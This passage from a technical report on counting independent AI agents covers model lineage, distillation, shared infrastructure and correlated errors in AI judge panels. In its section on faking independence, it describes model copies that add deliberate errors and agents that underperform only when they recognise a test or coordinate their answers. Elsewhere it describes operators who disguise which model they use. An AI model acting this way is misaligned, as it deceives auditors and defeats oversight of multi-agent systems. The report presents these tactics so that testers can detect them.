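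The writing held up much better. Its accuracy fell only from 81 to 77 percent, so a tester who expects deception should ignore the names and read the text. (Both figures are higher than in the main experiment, probably because these runs covered fewer models and a single task that the classifier already knew.)

The instruction hid the model's name but did not change its writing style. An operator could add a sentence asking for a different style, or have a second model rewrite the first one's output. The text would then presumably carry the second model's habits, and a tester might confidently identify the wrong model. If several operators with different models used the same rewriting service, a tester could also wrongly conclude that their agents shared a model.

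### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a new model, the student, on the answers of an existing one, the teacher. The student can start from its own random weights, so that nothing in it descends from the teacher's, yet its training rewards it for answering as the teacher would. It may well learn some of the teacher's mistakes too. ("Testing for shared evidence and correlated errors" deals with how far different models err together.)

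None of the tests above closes this gap. Under Zhu and colleagues' definition, a student with its own starting weights is independent of its teacher. Their second test did link GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to a smaller distilled version, but they class that pair as dependent, presumably because the student also inherited some of the teacher's weights.

The training-order test might do better in principle. A student's answers depend on its teacher's, which depend slightly on the order of the teacher's training data, so a very faint trace of that order could survive in the student. But Kuditipudi and colleagues demonstrated the test mainly on fine-tuned versions of the original model, in which the trace should be much stronger.

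Similar answers could come from distillation or from shared training data. In Pasquini and colleagues' experiment, many models falsely identified themselves as older commercial models. The researchers think this happened either because those names are common in training data or because developers had distilled the older models. A tester who merged every model that identified itself as Claude 3.5 Sonnet would combine 13 of the 15, even though that shared answer may have come from training on the same websites.

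The gap can change the result a lot. Suppose five models each run a fifth of the agents on a platform, and each model started from its own random weights. A weight test gives an effective number of 5. If three of the models learned mainly from the answers of a fourth, and the tester counts those four as one lineage, the effective number is 1.5.

Distillation is also a matter of degree. A developer might take 1 percent of the training data from another model's answers, or nearly all of it, and there is no obvious point at which the student stops being a separate lineage. For now, the best evidence is probably the developer's account of which models' answers went into the training data. An auditor can ask for this account and recalculate the effective number, counting each declared teacher and its students as one. Developers who distilled a rival's model against its terms of use have a reason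 to hide it.

### How many base models deployed agents use

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, documented 30 widely used general-purpose agents on the market at the end of 2025. They found that nearly all rely on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini model families. Only those three companies and Chinese developers ran their own models. They point out that a price change, an outage or a decline in safety at one of the three companies could affect many products at once.

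Their paper does not report how many agents use each family, so calculating an effective number requires assumptions. Five of the 30 agents come from companies incorporated in China. The table is based on the assumptions that each of these five has its own lineage, that the other 25 each use one of the three families, and that each family is a single lineage.

| How the other 25 agents divide among the three families | HHI | Effective number of lineages |
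|---|---|---|
| 9, 8 and 8 | 0.24 | 4.2 |
| 15, 5 and 5 | 0.31 | 3.2 |
| 23, 1 and 1 | 0.60 | 1.7 |

Under these assumptions, 30 product names amount to about 1.7 to 4.2 lineages. Reilly's lineage diversity indicator is meant to report this kind of figure (see "Choosing which kind of independence to test"). If the five Chinese agents all descended from one base model, the top of the range would fall to 3.8.

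The assumption about families could make the count of lineages too low or too high. A company may train successive generations of a model from new random weights, in which case a weight test would find several lineages behind a name such as GPT. Distillation between companies would reduce the number of separate lineages. The assumption that each product uses one family also simplifies, because nine of the 30 agents let customers choose among models from different companies. The lineage of those agents depends on what customers choose, which only usage logs could show. Other products don't offer this choice. For example, HubSpot's Breeze agents, which businesses set up for sales and support, run only on OpenAI's models.

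Staufer and colleagues chose well-known products that people can use without writing software. Agents that people assemble themselves may be more varied. Pasquini and colleagues drew their 15 models partly from the most used on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. These 15 came from 12 brands, most of them outside the three large families. They are not a fair sample either, because many of the most capable commercial models refused to carry out the attacks and were therefore left out.

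The table also gives every product the same weight, whether it has a thousand users or a hundred million. An effective number weighted by use could be much lower. If products built on one model family handled 70 percent of all agent activity, the effective number could not exceed 2.04, however many other lineages shared the rest.

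## Testing for shared infrastructure

Agents with different operators and unrelated models can still fail together if they run in the same data centre or call the same outside service. Shared infrastructure can also suggest a shared operator, because someone who runs fifty agents will often set them all up the same way on the same servers. A shared data centre matters to anyone guarding against an outage, but it is weak evidence of a shared operator, because most customers of a large cloud company have nothing to do with one another.

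### Control and exposure

The power to instruct or alter an agent matters more for counting votes than the power to switch it off. A cloud company can switch off every agent on its machines, so a literal reading of "operator" makes it the operator of them all.

| What agents share | What the party in charge of it can do | What sharing usually means |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud host | Stop the agents | Exposure, or control if the agents also share a customer account |
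| Network | Cut off or delay the agents' traffic | Exposure |
| Model interface provider (the service that answers the agents' requests to a model) | Stop the agents, or change the model behind them | Mainly exposure |
| Orchestration software | Change the agents' tasks, if they all use one hosted system | Control if hosted, exposure to the same bugs if each operator runs a copy |
| Credential store | Act as any agent whose keys it holds | Control |
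| Update channel | Replace the agents' code or instructions | Control if updates install automatically |

Orchestration software includes harnesses. Reid and colleagues mention Claude Code, Codex and the open-source OpenClaw. Two companies that each run their own copy of OpenClaw share its bugs, but neither can direct the other's agents. Reilly lists inherited credentials and dependence on a single control plane among the routine, non-hostile ways one participant absorbs another.

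An agent depends on several suppliers, so the groups overlap. In the loan example, suppose that each model's developer serves it over the internet. A fire at data centre 1 would stop A, C and D, while a fault in the service for model Y would stop B, C and D. An auditor who merged every pair with a common supplier would put all four agents in one group, although no single failure would stop all four. A more useful measure is the share of agents that each supplier could stop, which is 75 percent for data centre 1 and for model Y, and 25 percent for data centre 2 and for model X.

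### Collecting and clustering traces

To look for common operators, a tester first records what each agent reveals when it connects:

- *Addresses*: the agent's network address and the company that holds the surrounding range.
- *Certificates*: the names on any certificate the agent presents, and when the issuer created it. Forty certificates from the same minute suggest a single set-up script.
- *Timing*: when the agent starts, stops and changes version.
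- *Software traces*: library versions, the order of fields in a request, the wording of error messages.

The tester then has to decide how much weight to give each match. Suppose one pair of agents in a hundred shares an operator, and every operator sets up all its agents alike. A match then multiplies the odds of a common operator by one over the trait's frequency among operators. If 30 percent of operators use a certain cloud, finding two agents on it raises the probability of a common operator only to about 3 percent. If one operator in 10,000 has a certain mistyped setting, finding it in two agents raises the probability to about 99 percent. Clustering that gives both matches the same weight will merge most of the cloud's customers as if they shared an operator.

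After clustering the agents, the tester checks the clusters against agents whose operators are already known, perhaps from ownership records. This gives two error rates: the share of linked pairs that have different operators, and the share of pairs with the same operator that the clustering missed. The second rate is probably higher among operators who are hiding, and they are rarely in the comparison set.

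Even an exact match of addresses doesn't prove that agents share an operator. The 824 addresses that GreyNoise found behind six false crawler names point strongly to a common source, but that source could be one attacker or a service that rents the same addresses to several. An operator can also easily appear to be several by renting addresses on many networks, which spreads its agents across many clusters.

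### How Tor groups its relays

Tor, a network that hides who is visiting which website, has used a test of this kind for two decades. A user's traffic normally passes through three volunteer-run relays. Someone who runs both the first and the last can compare the timing of the traffic to work out who is visiting which website, so the relays need different operators.

The Tor Project's *Path selection and constraints* currently prohibits a path from including two relays from the same family or network range. A family is a set of relays that declare a common operator, either by naming one another or by sharing a family ID. By default, a network range is a block of 65,536 IPv4 addresses or all IPv6 addresses with the same first 32 bits.

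Relays in a family have to name each other. Otherwise, nickm (2025) explains in *Happy Families*, an attacker's relay could put itself in a "fake family" with every relay the attacker did not run, and users who picked it would then avoid all the honest relays for the rest of the path. Mutual naming is cumbersome, however, because a family of 100 relays needs 9,900 entries. Under the newer method, each relay instead carries one certificate signed with the family's key, but if that key leaks, an adversary's relay can falsely claim to belong. Support for the last Tor version that needed the old lists ended on 1 June 2026, according to nusenu (2026) in *relayor v26.2.0 is released*.

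Tor's family rule relies on operators to declare honestly which relays they run together, and nothing forces an attacker to do so. The address-range rule needs no declaration, but an attacker can avoid it by renting addresses in two ranges. It also treats unrelated operators in the same range as one party. This mistake does little harm in Tor, because a user who has to skip one relay can choose among thousands of others, but using the same rule to count operators would give the wrong number.

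Strict limits also inconvenience honest operators. Tor once allowed only two relays per IP address to hinder Sybil attacks. It raised the limit to four and then eight in 2023 to make better use of available machines, according to the Tor Project's *8 relays pers IP address are allowed* (2023).

### Searching for undeclared groups

In *Identifying and characterizing Sybils in the Tor network*, Winter, Ensafi and colleagues (2016) used four methods to search nine years of Tor's public records for relays that looked or behaved alike.

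The first counts the relays that join or leave each hour. A script the Tor Project already used raised an alert when at least 50 unfamiliar relays appeared at once (six was typical). When run on the nine years of records, it raised 47 alerts, all apparently justified. But an attacker who added 40 relays an hour would usually have escaped notice, and could have added 4,600 in under five days.

The second method compares uptime. Winter and colleagues recorded whether each relay was online in each hour of a month, calculated the correlation *r* between each pair of records, and used 1 − *r* as the distance for clustering. Relays that always went on and off together had a distance of zero. The method can't compare relays that never go offline, because correlation with a constant record is undefined. The largest group they found, 4,615 relays in Google's cloud in December 2014, showed up clearly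 under both methods.

The third method looks for addresses whose relays keep changing their keys, because attackers have changed keys to take over chosen positions in Tor's directory of hidden services. The fourth starts from one suspicious relay and ranks the others by how similar their configurations are to that relay's, measured by the number of single-character edits needed to turn one into the other.

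Winter and colleagues measured accuracy only for the fourth method. For a relay in a group of *n*, they took the *n* − 1 closest matches and calculated what fraction belonged to the group. With declared families, 66 percent of searches were perfect. With groups of malicious relays, which the researchers had identified by the relays' identical attacks, no search was perfect and 59 percent scored between 0.3 and 0.6. A score of 0.4 means that the search missed 60 percent of the other members and returned outsiders in their place. The researchers expect these results to overstate the accuracy, since they could test the method only on groups they had already found.

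Six of the 20 groups that Winter and colleagues describe escaped all four methods. One attacker, who redirected visitors from Bitcoin websites to imitation sites, added relays gradually and gave them different names, ports and software versions. The researchers linked those relays only by sending test traffic through them and seeing the same attack each time (see "Testing behaviour under adversarial conditions").

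Grouping relays by network address could split up one attacker's relays or lump together relays run by different people. Winter and colleagues believe that one group of relays, spread over 73 countries, was a botnet, a set of hijacked computers under one attacker's command. Grouped by address, these relays would have looked as if many separate volunteers ran them. The researchers found the group by its shared nickname, "default", and its port numbers, but admit that they may have included unrelated relays. In another case, many relays in one block of addresses kept changing their keys, as an attacker's would. The block's owner explained that it belonged to a VPN service, which routes many customers' traffic through shared addresses, and several of those customers were apparently running relays.

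Timing can also cause false merges. After researchers disclosed the Heartbleed security flaw in 2014, the Tor Project blocked relays that had not replaced their keys, and about 1,700 disappeared from the network, most of them at the same moment. They had identical gaps in their uptime because of the Tor Project's decision, not because they had the same operator. The rate of such false merges is unknown because Winter and colleagues had no reliable record of who ran each relay.

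These error rates apply to relays, and nobody appears to have published comparable ones for AI agents. Unlike relays, agents don't have to publish their configuration, so someone testing them will usually have less to compare.

### Distinct operators for certificate logs

Browsers instead keep a list of recognised operators of public certificate logs. A website proves its identity with a certificate from a certificate authority. Authorities submit certificates to the logs so that wrongly issued ones are visible, and each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to publish the certificate. An operator with two logs could sign a timestamp from each without publishing the certificate in either.

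Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires a certificate valid for up to 180 days to carry timestamps from at least two different logs, and a longer-lasting one from at least three. At least two of the timestamps must come from different operators, so a single operator cannot satisfy the rule however many logs it sets up. Chrome adopted the operator requirement in 2022. Before that, one timestamp had to come from a log that Google ran (O'Brien, 2022, *Chrome CT Policy Update*). Firefox also requires different operators. It recognises the logs on Chrome's list (Wilson, 2025, *Updated Mozilla CT Log Policy*).

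Two operators count as distinct if they have separate entries on that list. Google's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* treats an application from a new operator as an assertion that it is organisationally independent of the existing ones, and requires operators to report any change. The rule therefore stops one operator from meeting it with extra logs, but two companies that concealed a common owner could still pass. When Mozilla, which develops Firefox, was considering such a rule, Markham (2016) noted in *Log diversity requirements for Mozilla* that somebody would have to define "the same entity". Chrome uses its list as the definition, which is practical, but its reliability depends on how well each entry is checked.

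Different operators can also share a weakness. Hardenize, a web security company, pointed out in an older post that most logs ran the same codebase, so one critical flaw could compromise several of them. It added that the law could compel operators in the same country to do the wrong thing. Chrome's rule covers neither risk, because it checks only who runs the logs.

When a log changes operators, Chrome still attributes each timestamp to whoever ran the log when it issued the timestamp. If a registry similarly recorded who ran each agent when it voted, it could recount old votes correctly after one company bought another's agents.

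### What hardware attestation proves

Some processors can prove which software they are running. As the software loads, the processor computes a hash of it, a short code that would almost certainly differ if any part of the software did. A tester sends a fresh random number, and the processor signs the number and the hash with a key built into the chip or derived from one. A certificate from the manufacturer shows that the key belongs to a genuine chip. The tester then compares the hash with that of a program she has inspected. (Reilly's attestation records are different, since they are statements signed by a person or organisation.)

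A valid answer shows that a known program started on a genuine processor. If the answer also identifies the chip, the tester can see whether two agents run on the same machine. But the answer does not show who controls the agents, so Northbank could start one approved program on fifty machines in fifty cities, and every copy would pass. Grouping agents by hash can also wrongly link independent ones, because fifty unconnected banks that run the same approved program would all have the same hash.

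The proof also has gaps. The hash usually covers what the machine loaded at the start, not the instructions an agent receives later. The proof does not cover a model that the agent calls on another machine. Someone with physical access to the machine may be able to extract the signing key, and the suspected operator may well have that access.

Attestation is most useful when the inspected program accepts commands from only one named key. The tester then knows which key can command the agent but still has to find out who holds it. "Testing for a shared operator" covers that problem.

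### Outages as evidence of common dependence

An outage can reveal a dependence that nobody has disclosed. On 25 February 2026, errors rose on a single model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) lists five affected services: the public chat site, the developer console, the programming interface, the coding tool and the government service. These services were not independent backups for one another, at least while they relied on that model.

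A larger case followed on 3 September. According to International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*, user reports of problems with ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and the coding tool Cursor all jumped within about half an hour. Cursor's dependence is the clearest, because the company blamed its problems on the Grok and Claude failures. Protos' *Vibe coders faced with frontier AI outage* reports that Cursor's cloud agents, automations and review agents were all affected. A customer who used the review agents to check the cloud agents' work could have lost both at once.

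The evidence that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok depend on something in common is much weaker. OpenAI blamed a routing error, and SpaceX blamed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis. Anthropic published no detailed explanation. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* leaves open whether the cause was coincidence or an unseen shared dependency. Users of one failed service may also have moved to its rivals and overloaded them, which would be a real dependence without any shared infrastructure.

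Services that fail often are more likely to fail together by chance. Suppose ChatGPT, Claude and Grok fail independently and at random times. If each has two outages a month, Claude and Grok will both fail within half an hour of a ChatGPT outage about once in 5,000 years. If each has a minor fault every second day, this will happen about once in 13 years. A tester therefore needs each service's history of faults before treating a simultaneous failure as evidence of shared infrastructure.

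User reports are a poor basis for this history. Reports about Gemini also rose on 3 September, but Google acknowledged only a problem with newly created access keys, not a full outage. Some of those users may have been reporting the wrong service. It is better to send every agent a simple request every few minutes and record which ones stop and recover together. Recovery times can be especially informative. Most Claude models recovered before Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 that day, so an agent that stayed down as long as those two probably relied on one of them.

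An agent that keeps working during an outage may still depend on the failed supplier, because its operator may have a backup. If many operators chose the same backup, their agents will appear independent until the backup fails too.

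## Testing for shared evidence and correlated errors

In the loan example, agents C and D belong to separate banks but worked from the same credit-rating report. If the rating agency overlooked a large debt, both agents will probably overlook it too, and a lender who has already heard from C may learn nothing from D.

Bara calls a report an epistemic Sybil if it adds no information about the truth to the reports someone already has. In his notation, this means

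*I*(Θ; *Z* | *R*) = 0

where Θ is the unknown fact, *R* the reports in hand and *Z* the new one. The left-hand side is the average amount by which *Z* reduces a reader's uncertainty about Θ once she knows *R*.

Even an honest agent produces an epistemic Sybil if it only summarises a colleague's report. Two agents with the same operator may not produce one if each reads different evidence, as Northbank's A and B did. Whether a report counts as an epistemic Sybil also depends on what the reader already has, since D's report would be informative to a lender who had never heard from C.

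### Why content alone cannot settle it

Suppose the question is whether the company will repay, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. Two agents, each right 70 percent of the time, answer yes.

If one agent copied the other, its answer adds no evidence, and the probability of repayment is 0.70. If they judged independently, both would answer yes with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 when the company will repay, and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 when it won't. The probability of repayment is then 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.845.

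The lender sees the same two answers in both cases, so any single probability she chooses will be off by at least 0.07 in one of them, even though she knows exactly how accurate the agents are. Better text analysis can't remove this error, because the reports could have the same wording in both cases. She needs evidence about how the agents produced their reports.

### The effective number of correlated reports

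Extra reports from a common source usually add some information. Two agents that read the same long document may each catch something the other missed. One way to measure the value of the extra reports is to estimate how many independent reports would give an equally accurate average.

Suppose that *m* reports each have an error with variance *v*, and that the errors of any two have correlation ρ. Adding up the errors gives a total variance of *mv* from the reports themselves plus *m*(*m* − 1)ρ*v* from the pairs. Averaging divides this by *m*², so the variance of the average is

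*v*(1 + ρ(*m* − 1)) / *m*

The average of *n* independent reports has variance *v*/*n*. The two are equal when

*n* = *m* / (1 + ρ(*m* − 1))

The formula for the effective number of reports comes from survey sampling, where people interviewed in the same neighbourhood tend to give similar answers.

| Error correlation | 3 reports | 10 reports | 32 reports | Unlimited reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
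| 0 | 3 | 10 | 32 | No limit |
| 0.05 | 2.7 | 6.9 | 12.5 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The effective number can never exceed 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.2, a million agents are worth less than five independent ones.

The formula assumes that all pairs are about equally correlated, and a Sybil attack can easily make that assumption false. Suppose a reader has three independent reports, and an operator then adds nine copies of one of them. Of the 66 pairs, 45 have a correlation of 1 and the rest 0, so the average correlation is 0.68 and the effective number of reports is 1.4. The evidence is still equivalent to three independent reports, but a plain average of all 12 gives most of the weight to the copied one. A tester should therefore remove known copies before applying the formula.

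### Thirty-two readings of one memo

Bara measured these correlations by giving a small language model short memos about fictional companies. Each memo gave one segment's revenue directly, a second as a percentage of the first, and a third as growth over an earlier quarter. The model had to calculate the total revenue. Because the companies were fictional, the model couldn't have learned the answer in training.

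Bara built an error into each memo, so even a perfect reader would be somewhat wrong, and the model made further errors in reading it. The memo errors had a variance of about 2,519 and the reading errors about 5,108. If separate readings of a memo share only the memo's error, their correlation is 2,519 / (2,519 + 5,108) = 0.33, and 32 readings count as about 2.8 independent reports.

The reading errors were also correlated, at 0.719, because the model tended to misread a given memo the same way each time. The shared variance is therefore 2,519 + 0.719 × 5,108, or about 6,190, which raises the total correlation to 0.81 and makes the 32 readings equivalent to only 1.2 independent reports.

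Treating reports as independent when they share evidence and errors makes a reader far too confident. Bara combined the reports into intervals that should contain the true revenue 95 percent of the time. When he treated the reports as independent, the intervals contained it 94.0 percent of the time with one report, but only 26.3 percent with 32 reports on the same memo. Each extra report narrowed the interval but barely improved the estimate. When he allowed for both the shared memo and the correlated misreadings, the intervals contained the true revenue between 94 and 95.3 percent of the time. He decided to test this fuller correction only after a simpler one had failed, though he estimated the correlation on separate data.

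Next, he kept the number of reports at 16 and varied the number of memos. With one memo, the method that assumed independence had coverage of 40 percent. With a separate memo for each report, its coverage was 92.7 percent, the same as that of the method that accounted for sources. Having many reports is therefore harmless if each has its own source.

Bara also tested software that groups reports by the similarity of their explanations. Each company had four reports, based on either one memo or four. He replaced the explanations with stock text in similar or different vocabulary and left the revenue estimates unchanged. Switching from similar to different vocabulary raised the average number of groups by 1.425. Using four memos instead of one raised it by 0.040, which is indistinguishable from zero.

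The wording result was almost guaranteed, because stock text written without reference to the memo can't reveal which memo the agent read. It shows that an operator who controls the wording can steer this kind of software, but it doesn't show how well the software works on ordinary reports. Two reports that repeat the same unusual mistake probably do have a common source.

All these experiments come from a preprint by a single author, who used one small model and one kind of synthetic memo. The general pattern follows from the mathematics, but the specific correlations of 0.33 and 0.719 may not hold for other agents.

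### Tracing reports to their roots

To test for shared evidence, an auditor needs a log of the documents, tool results and messages that each agent received before it wrote its report. The auditor traces each item back to an original observation, for example from an agent's briefing to a news article, then to the credit rating the article quotes. Reports that trace back to the same observation count as related. This puts B, C and D in one group and leaves A on its own.

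Separate roots don't prove independence. Bara points out that two datasets may sample the same population, and separate sensors may pick up the same environmental noise. The logs may also be incomplete, since an agent whose report counts for more when it appears independent has a reason to leave out its sources. An operator could also create extra roots by publishing the same false claim on ten websites. The number of roots in the logs is therefore an upper limit on the number of independent ones.

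Agents can also draw on their models' training, which retrieval logs don't record. An agent told only to paraphrase a report may correct it using what its model learned in training. That correction could be new evidence, but several agents running on related models may all make the same one.

Confidentiality can also make it hard to check whether reports share a source. A journalist may want to show that two reports come from different people without naming them. Bara suggests cryptographic proofs that two sets of sources don't overlap, but leaves their design to future work.

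### The first test of assumed independence

N-version programming raised a similar problem long before language models. Several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority result. This is far more reliable than a single program if the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do. According to Knight and Leveson, some earlier experiments had assumed independence and the others had not been designed to test it.

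Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were not allowed to discuss their programs with one another. Each program had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran it on a million more and compared its output with that of a heavily tested reference program.

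Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others succeeded on more than 99 percent of the tests. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more should have failed on the same test about 126 times in the million tests. This happened 1,255 times, and on two of those tests eight programs failed.

The students had made some of the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when the computer rounds numbers. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different orders. Many joint failures involved programs from both universities, so a shared teacher can't explain them all.

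Programs with the same mistake did not always fail on the same tests. The cosine error made each of the four programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made two or more fail on the same test only eight times. Knight and Leveson therefore based their statistical test on the programs' failures rather than the faults in the code.

Supporters of N-version programming criticised this result, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of misdescribing the work. Knight and Leveson's original claim covered only one small application, and they accepted that a system with enough versions might still be reliable enough.

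Language models have made it much cheaper to write extra versions of a program, and *Reliability via N-version programming* (Shape of Code, 2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with them again. The assumption that the versions fail independently still needs testing, which may be impossible for the most critical systems. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify this assumption when failures must be extremely rare. For example, if two programs each fail once in 100,000 runs, independence predicts one joint failure in ten billion runs.

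### Wrong answers that different models share

Language models from different companies also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong option when both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly.

| Set of questions | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
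| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Even independent models would agree on wrong answers more often than random choice predicts, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. The differences between pairs of models are more informative. On the Hugging Face questions, sharing a developer raised agreement by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by about 8. More accurate models also agreed more, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for these factors.

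Google's Text Unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Such unusually high agreement would be a good reason to test the two for common descent (see "Testing for shared training lineage").

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each employer interviews the quarter of applicants it ranks highest. If 20 employers rank at random, 0.3 percent of applicants get no interview. When each employer instead used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. Five or six employers ranking at random would leave out about the same proportion. This comparison exaggerates the effect of shared errors, because good employers would also agree about which applicants are unsuitable.

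To compare models of different accuracy, a tester has to allow for agreement by chance. Two independent models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right on 81 percent of questions and both wrong on 1 percent, so their results match on 82 percent. A standard measure, error consistency, is

*k* = (observed match − expected match) / (1 − expected match)

If the two models' results match on 91 percent of questions, *k* is 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) refined this measure by counting two different wrong answers as disagreement and by taking into account the models' confidence in each option.

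Goel and colleagues applied it to 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The researchers don't think question difficulty explains the trend, because harder questions increased the similarity only slightly.

Shared mistakes also bias models that grade other models. A large Qwen model from Alibaba judged 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of a Llama model's. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model got 51 percent right and the smaller Qwen model got 41 percent.

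### Panels of AI judges

Developers often ask several models to judge an answer and then take the majority verdict. Researchers have good data on these panels because they can compare the verdicts with known answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports on 21 judge configurations that checked product data for online shops. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested older open models and recent commercial ones.

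| Source | Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Nine models from seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | Configurations from several model families | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Five open models, each with two prompts | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
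| Hossain and colleagues | Six commercial and five open models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

The three commercial models in the fourth row have different developers, so a test of operators or brands would count them as three independent judges. Each was right on 91 to 93 percent of the items, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Two independent judges with error rates of 8 percent would both be wrong on 0.64 percent of items. At 7.7 times that rate, both are wrong on about 5 percent, so when one judge errs, the other also errs about 60 percent of the time. The sample was only 400 items, and the 95 percent interval for the correlation runs from 0.42 to 0.68. Even at a correlation of 0.42, the three judges are equivalent to only 1.6 independent judges.

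Choosing judges from different companies did not help much. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between commercial models from different companies and 0.40 between Google's own Gemini models. In Kohli's panel, the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. *SynthAVE* found a clearer difference, 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. Even at 0.34, a panel of any size has at most about three effective votes.

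Mixing strong and weak models reduced the correlation much more, to only 0.07 for pairs of one commercial and one open model. But the three commercial judges, with a much lower effective number than the mixed panel of 11, were right on 93.3 percent of items, compared with 91.5 percent for the mixed panel. A higher effective number means that the judges repeat one another less, not that they are more accurate.

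Kohli's judges had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items, and 29 of those verdicts were wrong. Independent judges would almost never be unanimously wrong. The panel's majority was right on 72.0 percent of items, barely more than the best single judge at 71.8 percent. Kohli estimates that independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94 percent. In his tests, more sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11 percent of such gaps, excluding a method that gave unstable results.

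This study's answer key is a weakness because it uses the majority opinion of 100 people, who were often divided, and a model that sides with a large minority hasn't clearly made an error. But even on the 179 items where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the nine judges counted as only 2.7 independent judges.

### How to run the test

A tester first needs questions that resemble the agents' real work and have known answers. Public benchmarks are convenient, but developers may have trained the agents' models on them, which could hide errors or create shared ones. Each agent should answer separately, with the options in random order so that a shared preference for the first option doesn't look like a shared opinion. The tester records each agent's exact answer, not just whether it is right, because errors harm a majority vote most when agents make the same one.

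The number of questions a test needs depends on how often the agents err. Kohli's estimate settled after about 200 items, but his judges were wrong on about a third of them. Two independent agents with an error rate of 8 percent would both be wrong on only one or two items in 200, which is too few for a reliable comparison. Testing agents that accurate requires either thousands of questions or harder ones.

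Next, the tester compares the joint errors with the number expected from individual accuracy. Suppose that out of 1,000 questions, one agent gets 100 wrong and another gets 200 wrong. If they err independently, both should be wrong on 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 20 questions. Suppose both are wrong on 80. The correlation is the excess as a share of all questions, divided by the product of the two standard deviations:

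(0.08 − 0.02) / √(0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.06 / 0.12 = 0.5

The two agents then count as 2 / 1.5, or 1.3.

Some of this overlap may arise because certain questions are hard for everyone. If all the errors fell on the same 500 hard questions, the agents' error rates on those questions would be 20 and 40 percent, and independent agents would both be wrong on 40 questions, not 20. The correlation within the hard questions would be about 0.41, so difficulty would explain part of the overlap.

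With many agents, the tester can sort the questions into bands of similar difficulty and shuffle each agent's errors within each band. This preserves the agents' accuracy and the effect of difficulty but breaks any other connection between their errors. When Kohli did this 10,000 times, the average correlation was 0.06, far below the observed 0.39. The difficulty ratings have to come from an outside measure, such as how much people disagree or how weaker models perform. If the tester rates questions by how many of the tested agents failed, the adjustment will remove the shared errors that the test is supposed to measure. Even a good outside measure may miss what makes a question hard for language models in particular.

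Whether to adjust error correlations for question difficulty depends on the purpose. The unadjusted correlation should be used to decide how much to trust agreement, because a joint error does the same damage whatever its cause. A test for a common model or source should adjust for difficulty, since hard questions produce overlapping errors even among unrelated agents. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would count as only 4.0 to 5.8 independent annotators on his items, so even a fairly high correlation is weak evidence that agents share an operator.

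The margin of error should come from resampling questions rather than individual votes. Ten judges voting on 100 questions produce 1,000 votes, but the sample is still only 100 questions. When Hossain and colleagues tested whether judges significantly preferred one set of answers, treating every vote as independent gave a significant result in up to 28 percent of trials where the analysis by question did not.

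The average correlation can also miss a group that fails together. Hossain and colleagues altered up to a fifth of their answer key so that judges with a similar bias were wrong on the same items. As the number of altered items grew, the panel's majority became less reliable, but the average correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0. This was presumably because judges inside and outside the group were failing on different items. A tester should therefore publish the correlation for every pair and look for clusters.

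An operator can also fake independence by adding errors. Suppose ten copies of a model all fail on the same 10 percent of questions and therefore count as one agent. If each copy also answers a random fifth of the other questions wrongly, the correlation between their errors drops to 0.29 and the ten copies count as 2.8 agents. Their accuracy falls from 90 to 72 percent, but if they can recognise the test, it falls only while they are being tested. Mixing known-answer questions into ordinary work makes the test harder to recognise. Agents could also coordinate their answers, and detecting that requires other tests (see "Testing behaviour under adversarial conditions").

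## Testing behaviour under adversarial conditions

An operator who expects an audit can prepare many things, such as company records, server addresses and the wording of reports. A challenge test changes something in one agent's situation and checks whether other agents react. Winter and colleagues ran a simple version when they sent test traffic through Tor relays.

### Why challenges outrank documents

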